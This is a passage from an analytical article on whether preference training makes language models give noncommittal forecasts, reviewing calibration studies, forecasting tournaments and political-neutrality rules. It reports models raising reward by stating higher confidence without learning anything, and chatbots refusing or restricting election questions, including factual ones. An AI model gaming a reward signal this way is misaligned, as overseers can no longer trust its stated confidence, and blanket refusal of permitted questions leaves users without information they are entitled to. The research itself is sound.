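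To find the cause, Leng and colleagues tested the models that supply the reward. They added random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence scores to existing answers and compared the rewards for the two versions of each answer. The high-confidence version usually got the higher reward, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the researchers gave the better answer low confidence and the worse answer high confidence, the reward models became much worse at picking the better one. A model trained on such rewards can therefore increase its reward by stating higher confidence, without learning anything about the question.

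Higher confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues describe calibration as declining after PPO, but their results are mixed. When Llama3-8B answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of the six datasets. On the commonsense questions it fell from 0.21 to 0.17, while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. On Mistral-7B, another small model, the error changed by less than 0.02 on every dataset. Stated confidence was already a poor guide to correctness before PPO. On the commonsense questions, a right answer from Llama3-8B had about a 59% chance of getting a higher confidence rating than a wrong one before PPO and 58% after, where random ratings would give 50%. For these models, the change in stated confidence is much clearer than any change in how informative it was.

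Training on checkable answers doesn't remove this overconfidence either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Calibration error fell from 34 to 32 percentage points on benchmarks like those in its training, but rose from 47 to 52 points on less familiar ones. The starting model was already post-trained, so the comparison shows the effect of an extra stage of training, not of all the training after the base model.

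*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. These values are well above the 50% midpoint. If models made forecasts in the same way, their probabilities would be too extreme.

### How raters treat uncertain wording

Zhou and colleagues studied how models express confidence in words rather than numbers. They distinguished strengtheners ("I'm certain it's"), weakeners ("I think it's"), and plain statements with neither. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, base models used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the preference-trained versions did the reverse. A supervised version of GPT-3 still resembled the base model, which suggests the change occurred during preference training.

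They then scored these phrases with an open reward model, using questions about capital cities. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. If we put these averages into the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain statement would beat a strengthened one in about 96% of comparisons and a weakened one in more than 99%. On average, the reward model gave lower scores to statements that included any comment on certainty, and the lowest to those that expressed doubt.

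The people whose ratings were used to train that reward model also disliked doubt, but much less strongly. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the answers they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. The two sets of results differ partly because the capital-city test varied little except the wording, while the human-rated answers also differed in content, length and quality.

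We can't infer from this result how raters would treat a middling forecast. "The chance is 50%" is a plain statement with no weakener, so a reward model like this one might score it above "I'm not sure, but maybe 75%", even though 75% is the bolder forecast. Training that removes doubtful wording could therefore leave noncommittal numbers unchanged and make them sound more authoritative. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones.

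### The loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model give the same answer more often. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models short stories whose numbers imply a probability. In one, a character draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must name its color. Red should get about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

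They compared base models with their chat versions on three sets of such problems, involving colored marbles, other objects and random numbers. The chat versions' average entropy was lower by 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits respectively, which left it at about half the entropy implied by the numbers in the problems. The base models were not reliable either. On the marble problems, they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the listed colors and the rest on other continuations.

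These are token probabilities, so a model that always writes "red" may still describe the odds correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

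The model could easily give that description because the prompt contained the numbers. In a harder test, it had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues compared the results with the real surveys using total variation distance, the share of responses that would have to move for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.46 when the model played many imaginary respondents one at a time, and 0.22 when it was asked once for the whole distribution. The model's written estimates were much more informative than the answers it gave when playing respondents.

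The collapse grew during post-training. In OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public, the distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Preference training was only one contributor. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B, whose published training had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Qwen2.5, instruction tuning caused the collapse, while further training on ordinary text and code did not.

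Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that models assign to each integer when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's probabilities were less even than the base model's. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 almost 100% of the time, while the base version did not favor 17.

Tuning also changed which numbers models picked. Tuned models almost never chose the ends of the range and, unlike base models, avoided round numbers. For numbers from 1 to 100, the most common favorite was 50 among base models, in 4 of 16 cases, and 42 among tuned models, in 13 of 33. Tuning therefore didn't give these models a general preference for 50. Stated confidence tends to come in multiples of 5, while the random picks avoid them, so the numbers a model favors evidently depend on what they are for.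 For that reason, little more can be concluded about forecasting from the random picks.

### Being sure of "50%"

A narrow distribution of answers doesn't imply a bold forecast, because a model can be almost certain to write "50%" or "85%". The table shows four imaginary models, each asked the same question 100 times.

| Answers over 100 attempts | Entropy of the answers | Average stated probability |
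|---|---|---|
| "85%" every time | 0 bits | 85% |
| "50%" every time | 0 bits | 50% |
| "75%", "80%", "85%", "90%" and "95%", 20 times each | 2.3 bits | 85% |
| "30%", "40%", "50%", "60%" and "70%", 20 times each | 2.3 bits | 50% |

Entropy measures how predictable a model's reply is, not how close the probability stated in it is to 0 or 1. Lower entropy after training is therefore compatible with noncommittal forecasts, as are the high confidence ratings that Leng and colleagues found.

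The loss of variety could by itself cause some noncommittal forecasts. Suppose a base model, asked about an election, writes "50%" in 40% of its attempts, "75%" in 35% and "85%" in 25%. Its average forecast is 67.5%. If training sharpens this distribution by raising each share to the fifth power and rescaling, the model writes "50%" in 62% of its attempts, "75%" in 32% and "85%" in 6%, and the average falls to about 60%. The average falls because "50%" was the most common answer at the start, even if nobody preferred the midpoint. If "85%" had been the most common answer, the same sharpening would have made the forecasts bolder.

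When researchers compare a model before and after training, a single reply from each version can differ because the model's typical estimate has moved, or only because its less common replies have disappeared. Asking the question many times and recording every stated number would tell these apart. The comparison also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model's confidence can be useful before it starts to reason and unreliable after it has finished, or the other way round, depending on how developers trained it.

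### When the prompt supplies the odds

A more direct test of compression is whether a model adjusts its judgment enough when it receives new information about the odds. *Represented but misread* (2026) ran this test on base and post-trained models from six families. The models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts did. Raising that share from 50% to 90% should raise the log-odds that each text came from an AI by 2.2.

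The base models adjusted their judgments toward the stated share, but only by 6% to 51% as much as they should have. If the stated share was 90% and the text gave no clue, their judgments would be between about 53% and 75%. People in similar experiments also adjust too little. After post-training, the models in five of the six families adjusted too much, and their judgments were more extreme in general.

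Here the base models gave compressed probabilities, and post-training made most of these models too extreme instead. This counts against the simple hypothesis more directly than the trivia results do, because the task required weighing evidence and not just recalling a fact. However, the judgments were about texts, not future events or politics. The paper speculates that post-trained models treat the stated share less as information to combine with the evidence and more as a hint about the expected answer. If so, the direction of the error may depend on the hint. The same model could give too extreme a number when a prompt seems to favor one answer, and a number too close to the middle when a political question seems to call for balance.

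## Do models hedge when they forecast real events?

The strongest AI forecasting systems now forecast almost as well as the best humans, which limits how much they can be hedging. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tests AI bots against ten professional forecasters in its FutureEval tournaments. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

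For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Suppose the professionals correctly gave 85% to the likelier outcome on every question and the bots gave it 60%. The bots would lose 35 points whenever that outcome happened and gain 98 whenever it didn't, for an average loss of about 15 points per question. The real gap was far smaller, so the best bots can't be hedging that heavily unless they make up for it with better information. The comparison would miss any hedging that both teams share, because it measures the bots against people rather than the ideal forecast.

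It is also weak evidence about the single reply an ordinary user gets from a chatbot, because bot makers add search tools to their models and combine repeated forecasts. Only the best bots came close to the professionals. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, and four professionals finished ahead of every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. The institute last collected predictions from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, in 2024, so its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

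A model can forecast accurately and still hedge mildly. Several research teams say they have found such hedging in their own systems, and most of them suspect that preference training or safety training causes it.

### Rare low probabilities in an early system

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised an early version of this suspicion in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Their system used two versions of GPT-4, which is now long out of date. It searched for news, wrote six forecasts from summaries of the articles, and combined them with a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of outliers. On 914 questions from forecasting platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, while the platforms' human crowds scored 0.149 (lower is better).

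Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. They noticed that the system rarely gave low probabilities and hypothesized that safety training had taught the model to hedge. Events it rated near 0% happened even less often than it predicted, and events it rated near 100% happened more often, as would be expected if its forecasts were pulled toward 50%. The system also fell further behind the crowd as a question's closing date approached and the evidence became more decisive.

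This compression can't have been severe, because Halawi and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated overall and found that standard recalibration methods did not improve its forecasts. A forecaster can also avoid low probabilities because it lacks information. Suppose the crowd has read an article that all but rules out an event, and forecasts 2%. A system whose search missed the article might forecast 20%, which would be justified if events that look similar, given the information it has, happen 20% of the time. Such a system needs better search, and moving its forecasts away from 50% would make them worse.

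Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned one of the two models in a way that could also have made it cautious. They generated 73,632 forecasts on past questions and kept only those that scored better than the crowd. This selection favors bold guesses that happened to be lucky. To guard against overconfidence, they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and trained the model to give the average of each remaining forecast and the crowd's.

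Suppose the crowd gave 60% to an event that later happened. A forecast of 90% was more accurate, but it would be left out of the training set because it was 30 points from the crowd's. A forecast of 74% would be included, but only after being averaged with the crowd's 60%, so the model would learn to answer 67%. No answer in the training set could differ from the crowd's by more than 7.5 points.

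The selection may also have left the model with few examples of very low forecasts. If the crowd said 3% and the event didn't happen, only a forecast below 3% could beat the crowd. A model that seldom went so low would have produced few such examples, so the fine-tuned model would have had little chance to learn to make very low forecasts. This is only a possible cause, because the published results don't compare how often the model gave low probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Also, three of the six forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues had not fine-tuned.

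They call that version the "base model", but it was a chat model that OpenAI had already post-trained. All 14 models in their initial tests had also been instruction-tuned, so their experiments can't show whether the models hedged less before safety training.

### The AIA Forecaster and the factor of √3

The claim that models hedge toward 50% because of RLHF appears most plainly in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), by Alur, Stadie and colleagues at a research lab of the investment firm Bridgewater. Their system runs a model, usually OpenAI's o3, ten times on each question. Each run does its own news search and produces a forecast. A supervisor, another instance of the model, then looks for disagreements among the runs and searches for facts that might resolve them.

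Alur and colleagues say that models often give around 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%, and that this bias likely comes from RLHF. They offer no test of that explanation. They do measure how much the forecasts improve when a formula moves them away from 50%. The formula, which they take from Baron and colleagues (2014), averages the log-odds of n forecasts and multiplies the result by a constant, d:

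log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = (d/n) · Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is an individual forecast and p̂ is the corrected one. With a single forecast, d does the same job as the calibration slope in the first section. The finished system uses a close relative of this formula, Platt scaling, which it applies to one combined forecast:

p̂ = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

Alur and colleagues set d to √3, about 1.73. They took this value from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, to avoid fitting the correction to their own test questions. The correction turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 85% into 95%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a reduction of about 6%. The finished system, including the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so the supervisor may have contributed a little of this gain.

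An improvement of this size suggests real but moderate compression. Alur and colleagues found that a d of 2.27 worked best on these questions. Correcting their example of a model that habitually says 60% instead of 85% would take a d of about 4.3, the slope worked out in the first section, so the example describes much stronger compression than they measured.

Even 2.27 is an imprecise estimate. Fitting the correction with one question left out each time, then testing it on that question, gave a score of 0.1071, only 0.0005 better than with √3. The score evidently changes very little between √3 (about 1.73) and 2.27, so 498 questions are too few to determine the best value precisely. The amount of compression may also depend on the questions. A correction fitted to Halawi and colleagues' question set improved the ForecastBench score only to 0.1104.

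### Averaging compresses people's forecasts too

Alur and colleagues also calculated the best value of d for the superforecasters, which was 1.72. The superforecasters' combined forecasts needed nearly the same correction that the AI system used, even though they involved no RLHF. Both sets of forecasts combine several estimates of the same event, which can produce compression even if none of the individual estimates is hedged.

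Baron and colleagues explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One reason is that random errors near the ends of the probability scale don't cancel out. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two forecasters miss by the same amount in log-odds, one saying 81% and the other 99%. Their average is 90%, because there is much more room for error below 95% than above it. Taking the median of many forecasts avoids this problem.

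The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that favors an event by 3 to 1. Each correctly says 75%. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds and get 9 to 1, or 90%. The average and the median are still 75%, so the combined forecast is too cautious even though each person was calibrated. Multiplying its log-odds by 2 gives the right answer. If both people had found the same clue, 75% would already be correct.

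The superforecasters' combined forecasts were medians of about eight people's estimates, so separate evidence is a more likely reason they needed extremizing than random errors near the ends of the scale. The AI system averaged its ten runs, so both problems could affect it. But the mean of the ten runs scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, so those errors probably made little difference.

Separate evidence should also matter less for the AI system than for people, because ten runs of one model have the same training and search tools, while eight people bring different knowledge to a question. If averaging were the only cause of compression, the AI system would probably need a smaller correction than the superforecasters. Its best value of d was larger, which is the study's best evidence that the individual runs were hedging. This evidence is weak, because the best value of d is so uncertain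 and the superforecasters may have had individual biases too.

Extremizing single runs would be a better test, since a single run involves no averaging. Alur and colleagues report that a randomly chosen run scored 0.1182, but they don't report the best value of d for such runs. They also say that changes to the prompt largely failed to reduce the hedging. The model could have a habit of hedging that instructions can't change, but averaging would explain the result equally well, because no prompt can remove compression that arises after the model has answered.

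### Two examples of hedging

Alur and colleagues print two pieces of o3's reasoning as examples of hedging. In one, o3 was asked whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months. It started from an estimate of 62%, considered interest rates, thin summer trading and election news, and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but 60% wasn't a timid forecast, because it almost exactly matched the historical frequency and few people can predict a month's movement in bond prices much better than that frequency does. Even if the true probability was 62%, the shift to 60% would add only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

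The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later. The model noted that the record had stood for 14 years, which implied about a 0.13% chance of someone breaking it in any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unlikely events. The weekly rate alone implies about a 99.4% chance that the record would last the month. But the month included the Paris Olympics, and swimmers break records more often at major competitions, so some reduction was reasonable.

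The model in the swimming example did lower its number for safety, but 97% is still far from 50%. Alur and colleagues also mention models that give 95% when the outcome is certain, because something unexpected might happen. This adds 0.0025 to the Brier score. Such caution may be a real habit, and a harmful one for anyone who needs to distinguish a 1-in-20 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk, but the resulting forecasts are not noncommittal.

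### An agent that abandoned its own analysis

A model shows a more striking kind of caution when it works out an answer and then gives a forecast that contradicts it. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting and research tools, had expert human forecasters examine 130 of the worst forecasts from its agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes several cases of this contradiction from the agent.

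In October 2025 the agent had to estimate the chance that voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York City's mayoral election. It found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million voters and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries. Multiplying these gave 1.34 million, just above the threshold. The agent then dismissed the ratio as "unstable across cycles" and put the chance at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

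The agent also gave an 8% chance that the United Nations Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year. Its reasoning had identified the most likely route, a resolution sponsored by the United States endorsing its own peace plan, and the Council adopted such a resolution on November 17. The agent gave a 10% chance that the American or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact with the other, though it noted that escalation creates pressure to talk. President Trump called President Maduro on November 21.

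FutureSearch suggests that pressure against overconfidence during RLHF could plausibly make a model unwilling to state well-supported conclusions. But the three forecasts all lean toward "no", or toward nothing unusual happening, rather than sitting near 50%. The first section distinguished this kind of lean from compression. Some forecasting prompts explicitly instruct a model to give extra weight to the status quo, so preference training isn't needed to explain the lean.

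The ballot forecast shows the difference most clearly. A calculation 3% above the threshold of 1.3 million supports only a modest lean toward "yes". If the result could typically be off by 10% in either direction, the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 62%. Compression would move 62% closer to 50%, but it could not lower it past 50% to the forecast of 25%. Extremizing by a factor of √3 would make the forecast worse, lowering it from 25% to 13%.

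The cases are also a poor guide to how often the agent hedges, because FutureSearch chose them from the agent's worst forecasts. The three forecasts above had Brier scores between 0.56 and 0.85, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so an audit of the worst forecasts will pass over noncommittal ones. The experts also already knew the outcomes, so they could easily see a correct argument in the agent's reasoning that had looked less convincing in October.

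The same audit also includes an overconfident forecast. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs on the case for a fall and one bullet point on the possibility that an election would reverse it. FutureSearch calls its examples of underconfidence rare.

### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

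The clearest contrary result comes from KalshiBench, a test built from questions on the American prediction market Kalshi. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models, without access to news, 300 questions that closed after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than stating the base rate of 40% every time, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.240.

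Nel suggests that RLHF may be partly to blame for overconfident forecasts, because people may rate confident answers as more helpful. Alur and colleagues blame the same training for forecasts that hedge too much. Neither Nel nor Alur and colleagues tested their explanation.

Some of the overconfidence that Nel reports probably comes from models misusing the scale. The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then to state, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. Many models seem to have written 90 instead, giving their confidence in their own answer. If they had followed the instructions, the number of "no" answers would roughly match the number of probabilities below 50%, which can be checked using Nel's published counts.

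| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%. Nel scored its numbers as chances of "yes", so an answer of "no, 96%" counted as a 96% forecast that the event would happen. If the event didn't happen, this correct answer received a Brier score of 0.92 instead of 0.0016. This helps explain why GPT-5.2's overall score was 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always forecasting 50%.

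The same problem affects Nel's most dramatic finding, that GPT-5.2 was right only 33.7% of the time when it was at least 90% confident. That figure is the share of those questions that resolved "yes", including many that the model had evidently answered "no". Across all confidence levels, these shares average 40%, the base rate of "yes" outcomes. If they measured accuracy, they would average 65%, the share of all GPT-5.2's answers that were right.

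The models are still overconfident after the correction, but less so. Nel counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no" when calculating average confidence, so the last two columns of the table are comparable whichever scale a model used. Every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, by about 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong about 28% of the time, which is far better than Nel's 33.7% suggests but still much too often.

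Claude Opus 4.5 is the only one of the five models whose numbers mostly look like chances of "yes", so its calibration is the easiest to judge. Events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time. Fitting a calibration line to its ten published groups gives a slope of roughly 0.5, so its forecasts were too extreme rather than too close to 50%, and moving them further from 50% would have made them less accurate. The groups are small, with only 20 forecasts in the highest one, but the overall pattern is clear.

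### The larger Polymarket test

Li and colleagues tested models on more questions, again without giving them access to news, and the forecasts were more modest and somewhat more accurate. On the later questions in their set of 3,000, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, which was not distinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which was clearly worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

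Li and colleagues conclude that the Claude models converge on the same hedged predictions. They base this on the correlation between the models' squared errors across questions. The average correlation between pairs of Claude models was 0.53 on earlier questions, some of which could have been in the models' training data, and 0.75 on later ones.

Shared errors are weak evidence of hedging. Suppose two models have no information about a set of events except that about 30% of them happen, and both forecast 30% every time. Each has a squared error of 0.49 when an event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though both are making the best forecast they can. The increase on later questions may show only that the models had less information about them.

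Opus's small reliability penalty from the first section doesn't show hedging either. Forecasts that are too cautious or too extreme can produce the same penalty, and Li and colleagues don't report a calibration slope, which would distinguish the two.

### Why the findings point in opposite directions

Different test setups could explain much of the disagreement. Alur and colleagues gave their model a good search tool and averaged ten forecasts, and the average was too cautious. Nel gave the models no news and used single forecasts, and Claude's were too extreme. A forecaster without news should stay close to the base rate on most questions, so even moderately extreme probabilities can be overconfident. With search, the same probabilities could be not extreme enough, and averaging would make them even less extreme.

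Alur and colleagues' results show how much the information matters. In August 2025 they ran their system on open prediction markets, with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, the Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Noncommittal forecasts can hardly score that badly, since a forecaster who always stays between 40% and 60% can't score worse than 0.36, even by leaning the wrong way every time. A forecaster who picks the right side half the time would have to state about 83% confidence to score 0.361.

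So without search, the system must have given many confident forecasts that turned out wrong. The extremizing step probably made them worse, and 64 markets is a small sample. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training pulls a model toward 50% whenever it is unsure, because the system was most overconfident when it had no news and therefore the least reason for confidence.

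### Before and after preference training

None of these studies compares the same model's forecasts before and after preference training. Halawi and colleagues, Alur and colleagues, FutureSearch, Nel, and Li and colleagues all tested models that had already been through it. The first three suggest that RLHF or safety training makes models cautious, and Nel suggests that RLHF makes them overconfident, but their data fit other explanations just as well. The studies show that some forecasting systems give probabilities that are slightly too moderate and that some models give ones that are too extreme, but they don't show what caused either problem.

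Comparing a chat model with a reasoning model such as o3 wouldn't isolate the effect of preference training, because developers also train reasoning models on checkable answers, which could change their forecasts too. The Polymarket test came closest to allowing a better comparison, between the base and tuned versions of the same model. It used two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and their developer, Alibaba, has also published the base versions, but Li and colleagues did not test those. The two tuned models barely matched the base rate or fell short of it, so even if the researchers had tested the base versions, any difference might not hold for models that forecast well.

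## What do political-neutrality rules ask for, and how do models respond to contested questions?

None of the main political-neutrality rules tells a model to give a probability near 50%. They mostly concern opinions on disputed values, and several require honesty about uncertainty, which should rule out saying 50% when the evidence supports 85%. If the rules push forecasts toward 50%, they must do so indirectly, through habits models learn when developers train and grade them for balance.

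### What the rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version built on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being open and honest, supporting people's agency, and taking care in their work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A model that gives a probability of 50% when its evidence supports 85% falls short of both values, because it misstates its uncertainty and gives the user less accurate information for choosing.

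Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had more specific rules about opinions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several from early 2025 in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*: take an objective point of view, be willing to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, treat no topic as off limits, and express uncertainty. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) notes that the December 2025 version dealt with politics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Neither heading separates forecasts from other questions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

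OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier scores in the House example follow the same order, from 0.0225 for an 85% forecast that proves right to 0.7225 for one that proves wrong.

The ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be, though, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. Suppose a grader gave the five outcomes 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1 and −10 points. A model that was 85% sure of its answer would earn 0.75 points on average by hedging and −0.65 by answering confidently. A grader who penalizes confident mistakes this heavily can therefore teach hedging while following the ranking exactly.

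Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to behave somewhat like a judge or a civil servant, serving people of every party and not volunteering opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer. It also wants Claude to express calibrated confidence and avoid deliberate vagueness.

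A forecast of 85% fits awkwardly into this scheme because the evidence favors one outcome but is less clear than it is for a settled fact. A model could easily misread the rules and treat every undecided election as a case of ambiguous evidence that calls for reticence, even though the request for calibrated confidence applies to uncertain questions too.

The US government's rule covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December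 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing both principles into agencies' contracts.

A forecast is a kind of analysis, so the truth-seeking principle plausibly covers it. Information about a future election is always incomplete, but a forecaster who says 85% already acknowledges this by leaving a 15% chance of the other result. The order therefore gives no reason to say 50%. It does give vendors a commercial reason to avoid looking partisan, and a vendor might decide that giving a probability far from 50% isn't worth the risk. Other governments' rules differ widely. Timoneda points out that China requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", while the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models cover transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

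Google has relied on refusal, announcing in late 2023 that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot, now called Gemini, would answer. A restriction by topic can block factual questions (who won last time) and forecasts (who is likely to win) along with value questions (whom to vote for). When a model refuses to forecast, it gives no probability at all, rather than one near 50%. The limits have also varied between products. Katz reported that AI Mode wouldn't name the winner of the 2020 election but Gemini would. They can also vary with the user's language. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but only 19% when asked in English.

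### Do evaluations reward hedging?

Developers also test their models for political bias, and a test can influence a model more than the rule it is based on if developers train the model to score well. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used about 500 prompts that varied in political slant. A grader model checked responses for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side of an issue, and refusing without a good reason.

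Refusing to forecast could count as one of these faults, but stating 85% does not. Because covering only one side is a fault, a model might add the other side's case, such as a paragraph in a forecast about how the underdog could win. That would be verbal hedging, and it could leave the probability unchanged.

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation paired prompts that requested the same task from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy. It measured whether the model helped both sides equally, how often it refused, and how often its answers acknowledged opposing perspectives. For the last measure, the grader looked for counterarguments, caveats and expressions of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.1 included them in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Anthropic treated a higher share as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often.

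*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), which adapts Anthropic's method, counts the same features as hedging. Its published instructions define hedging as the use of opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and have an AI judge rate it from 1 (none) to 5 (so much that the answer becomes noncommittal or overly balanced). A developer who trained a model to raise its score for opposing perspectives would therefore be training it to hedge in words.

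The grade for equal treatment gives no such reward. In their version, Amayuelas and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore counterarguments when it compares the quality of two arguments, and to consider only the evidence for the side the user asked about. The two answers may also differ in content. If a model said that Democrats had an 85% chance of winning the House and Republicans a 15% chance of keeping it, it would have helped with both requests and should pass. A model that said 50% both times should also pass, so this kind of test can't distinguish an informative forecast from an empty one. A model that refused both times should pass too, which is why refusals need a separate measure.

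Anthropic has described a more direct link between neutrality and training. In the post introducing its evaluation, it said it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that show certain character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A grader that applied this trait to forecasts could favor 50% for the same reason as the AI judge described earlier, but Anthropic hasn't reported applying it to forecasts.

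### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

The rules differ partly because neutrality has no single meaning. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that a model can only approximate neutrality, in part because even moderate views are a political position. They also argue that inaction implicitly favors the stronger side.

They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to a single answer, a whole system or all the systems in use. The last column of the table extends their scheme to the House forecast.

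| Approximation | What it means | A forecast for the House |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | No number |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | "All 435 seats are up for election" |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Published estimates of 75%, 93% and 99%, with the reasons for each |
| Output transparency | The model labels the bias in its answer | 85%, with a note on the possible slant of its sources |
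| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | 85%, whoever asks |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | A higher number for Democrats than for Republicans |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | A published record of errors for and against each party |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist | Several models' forecasts to compare |

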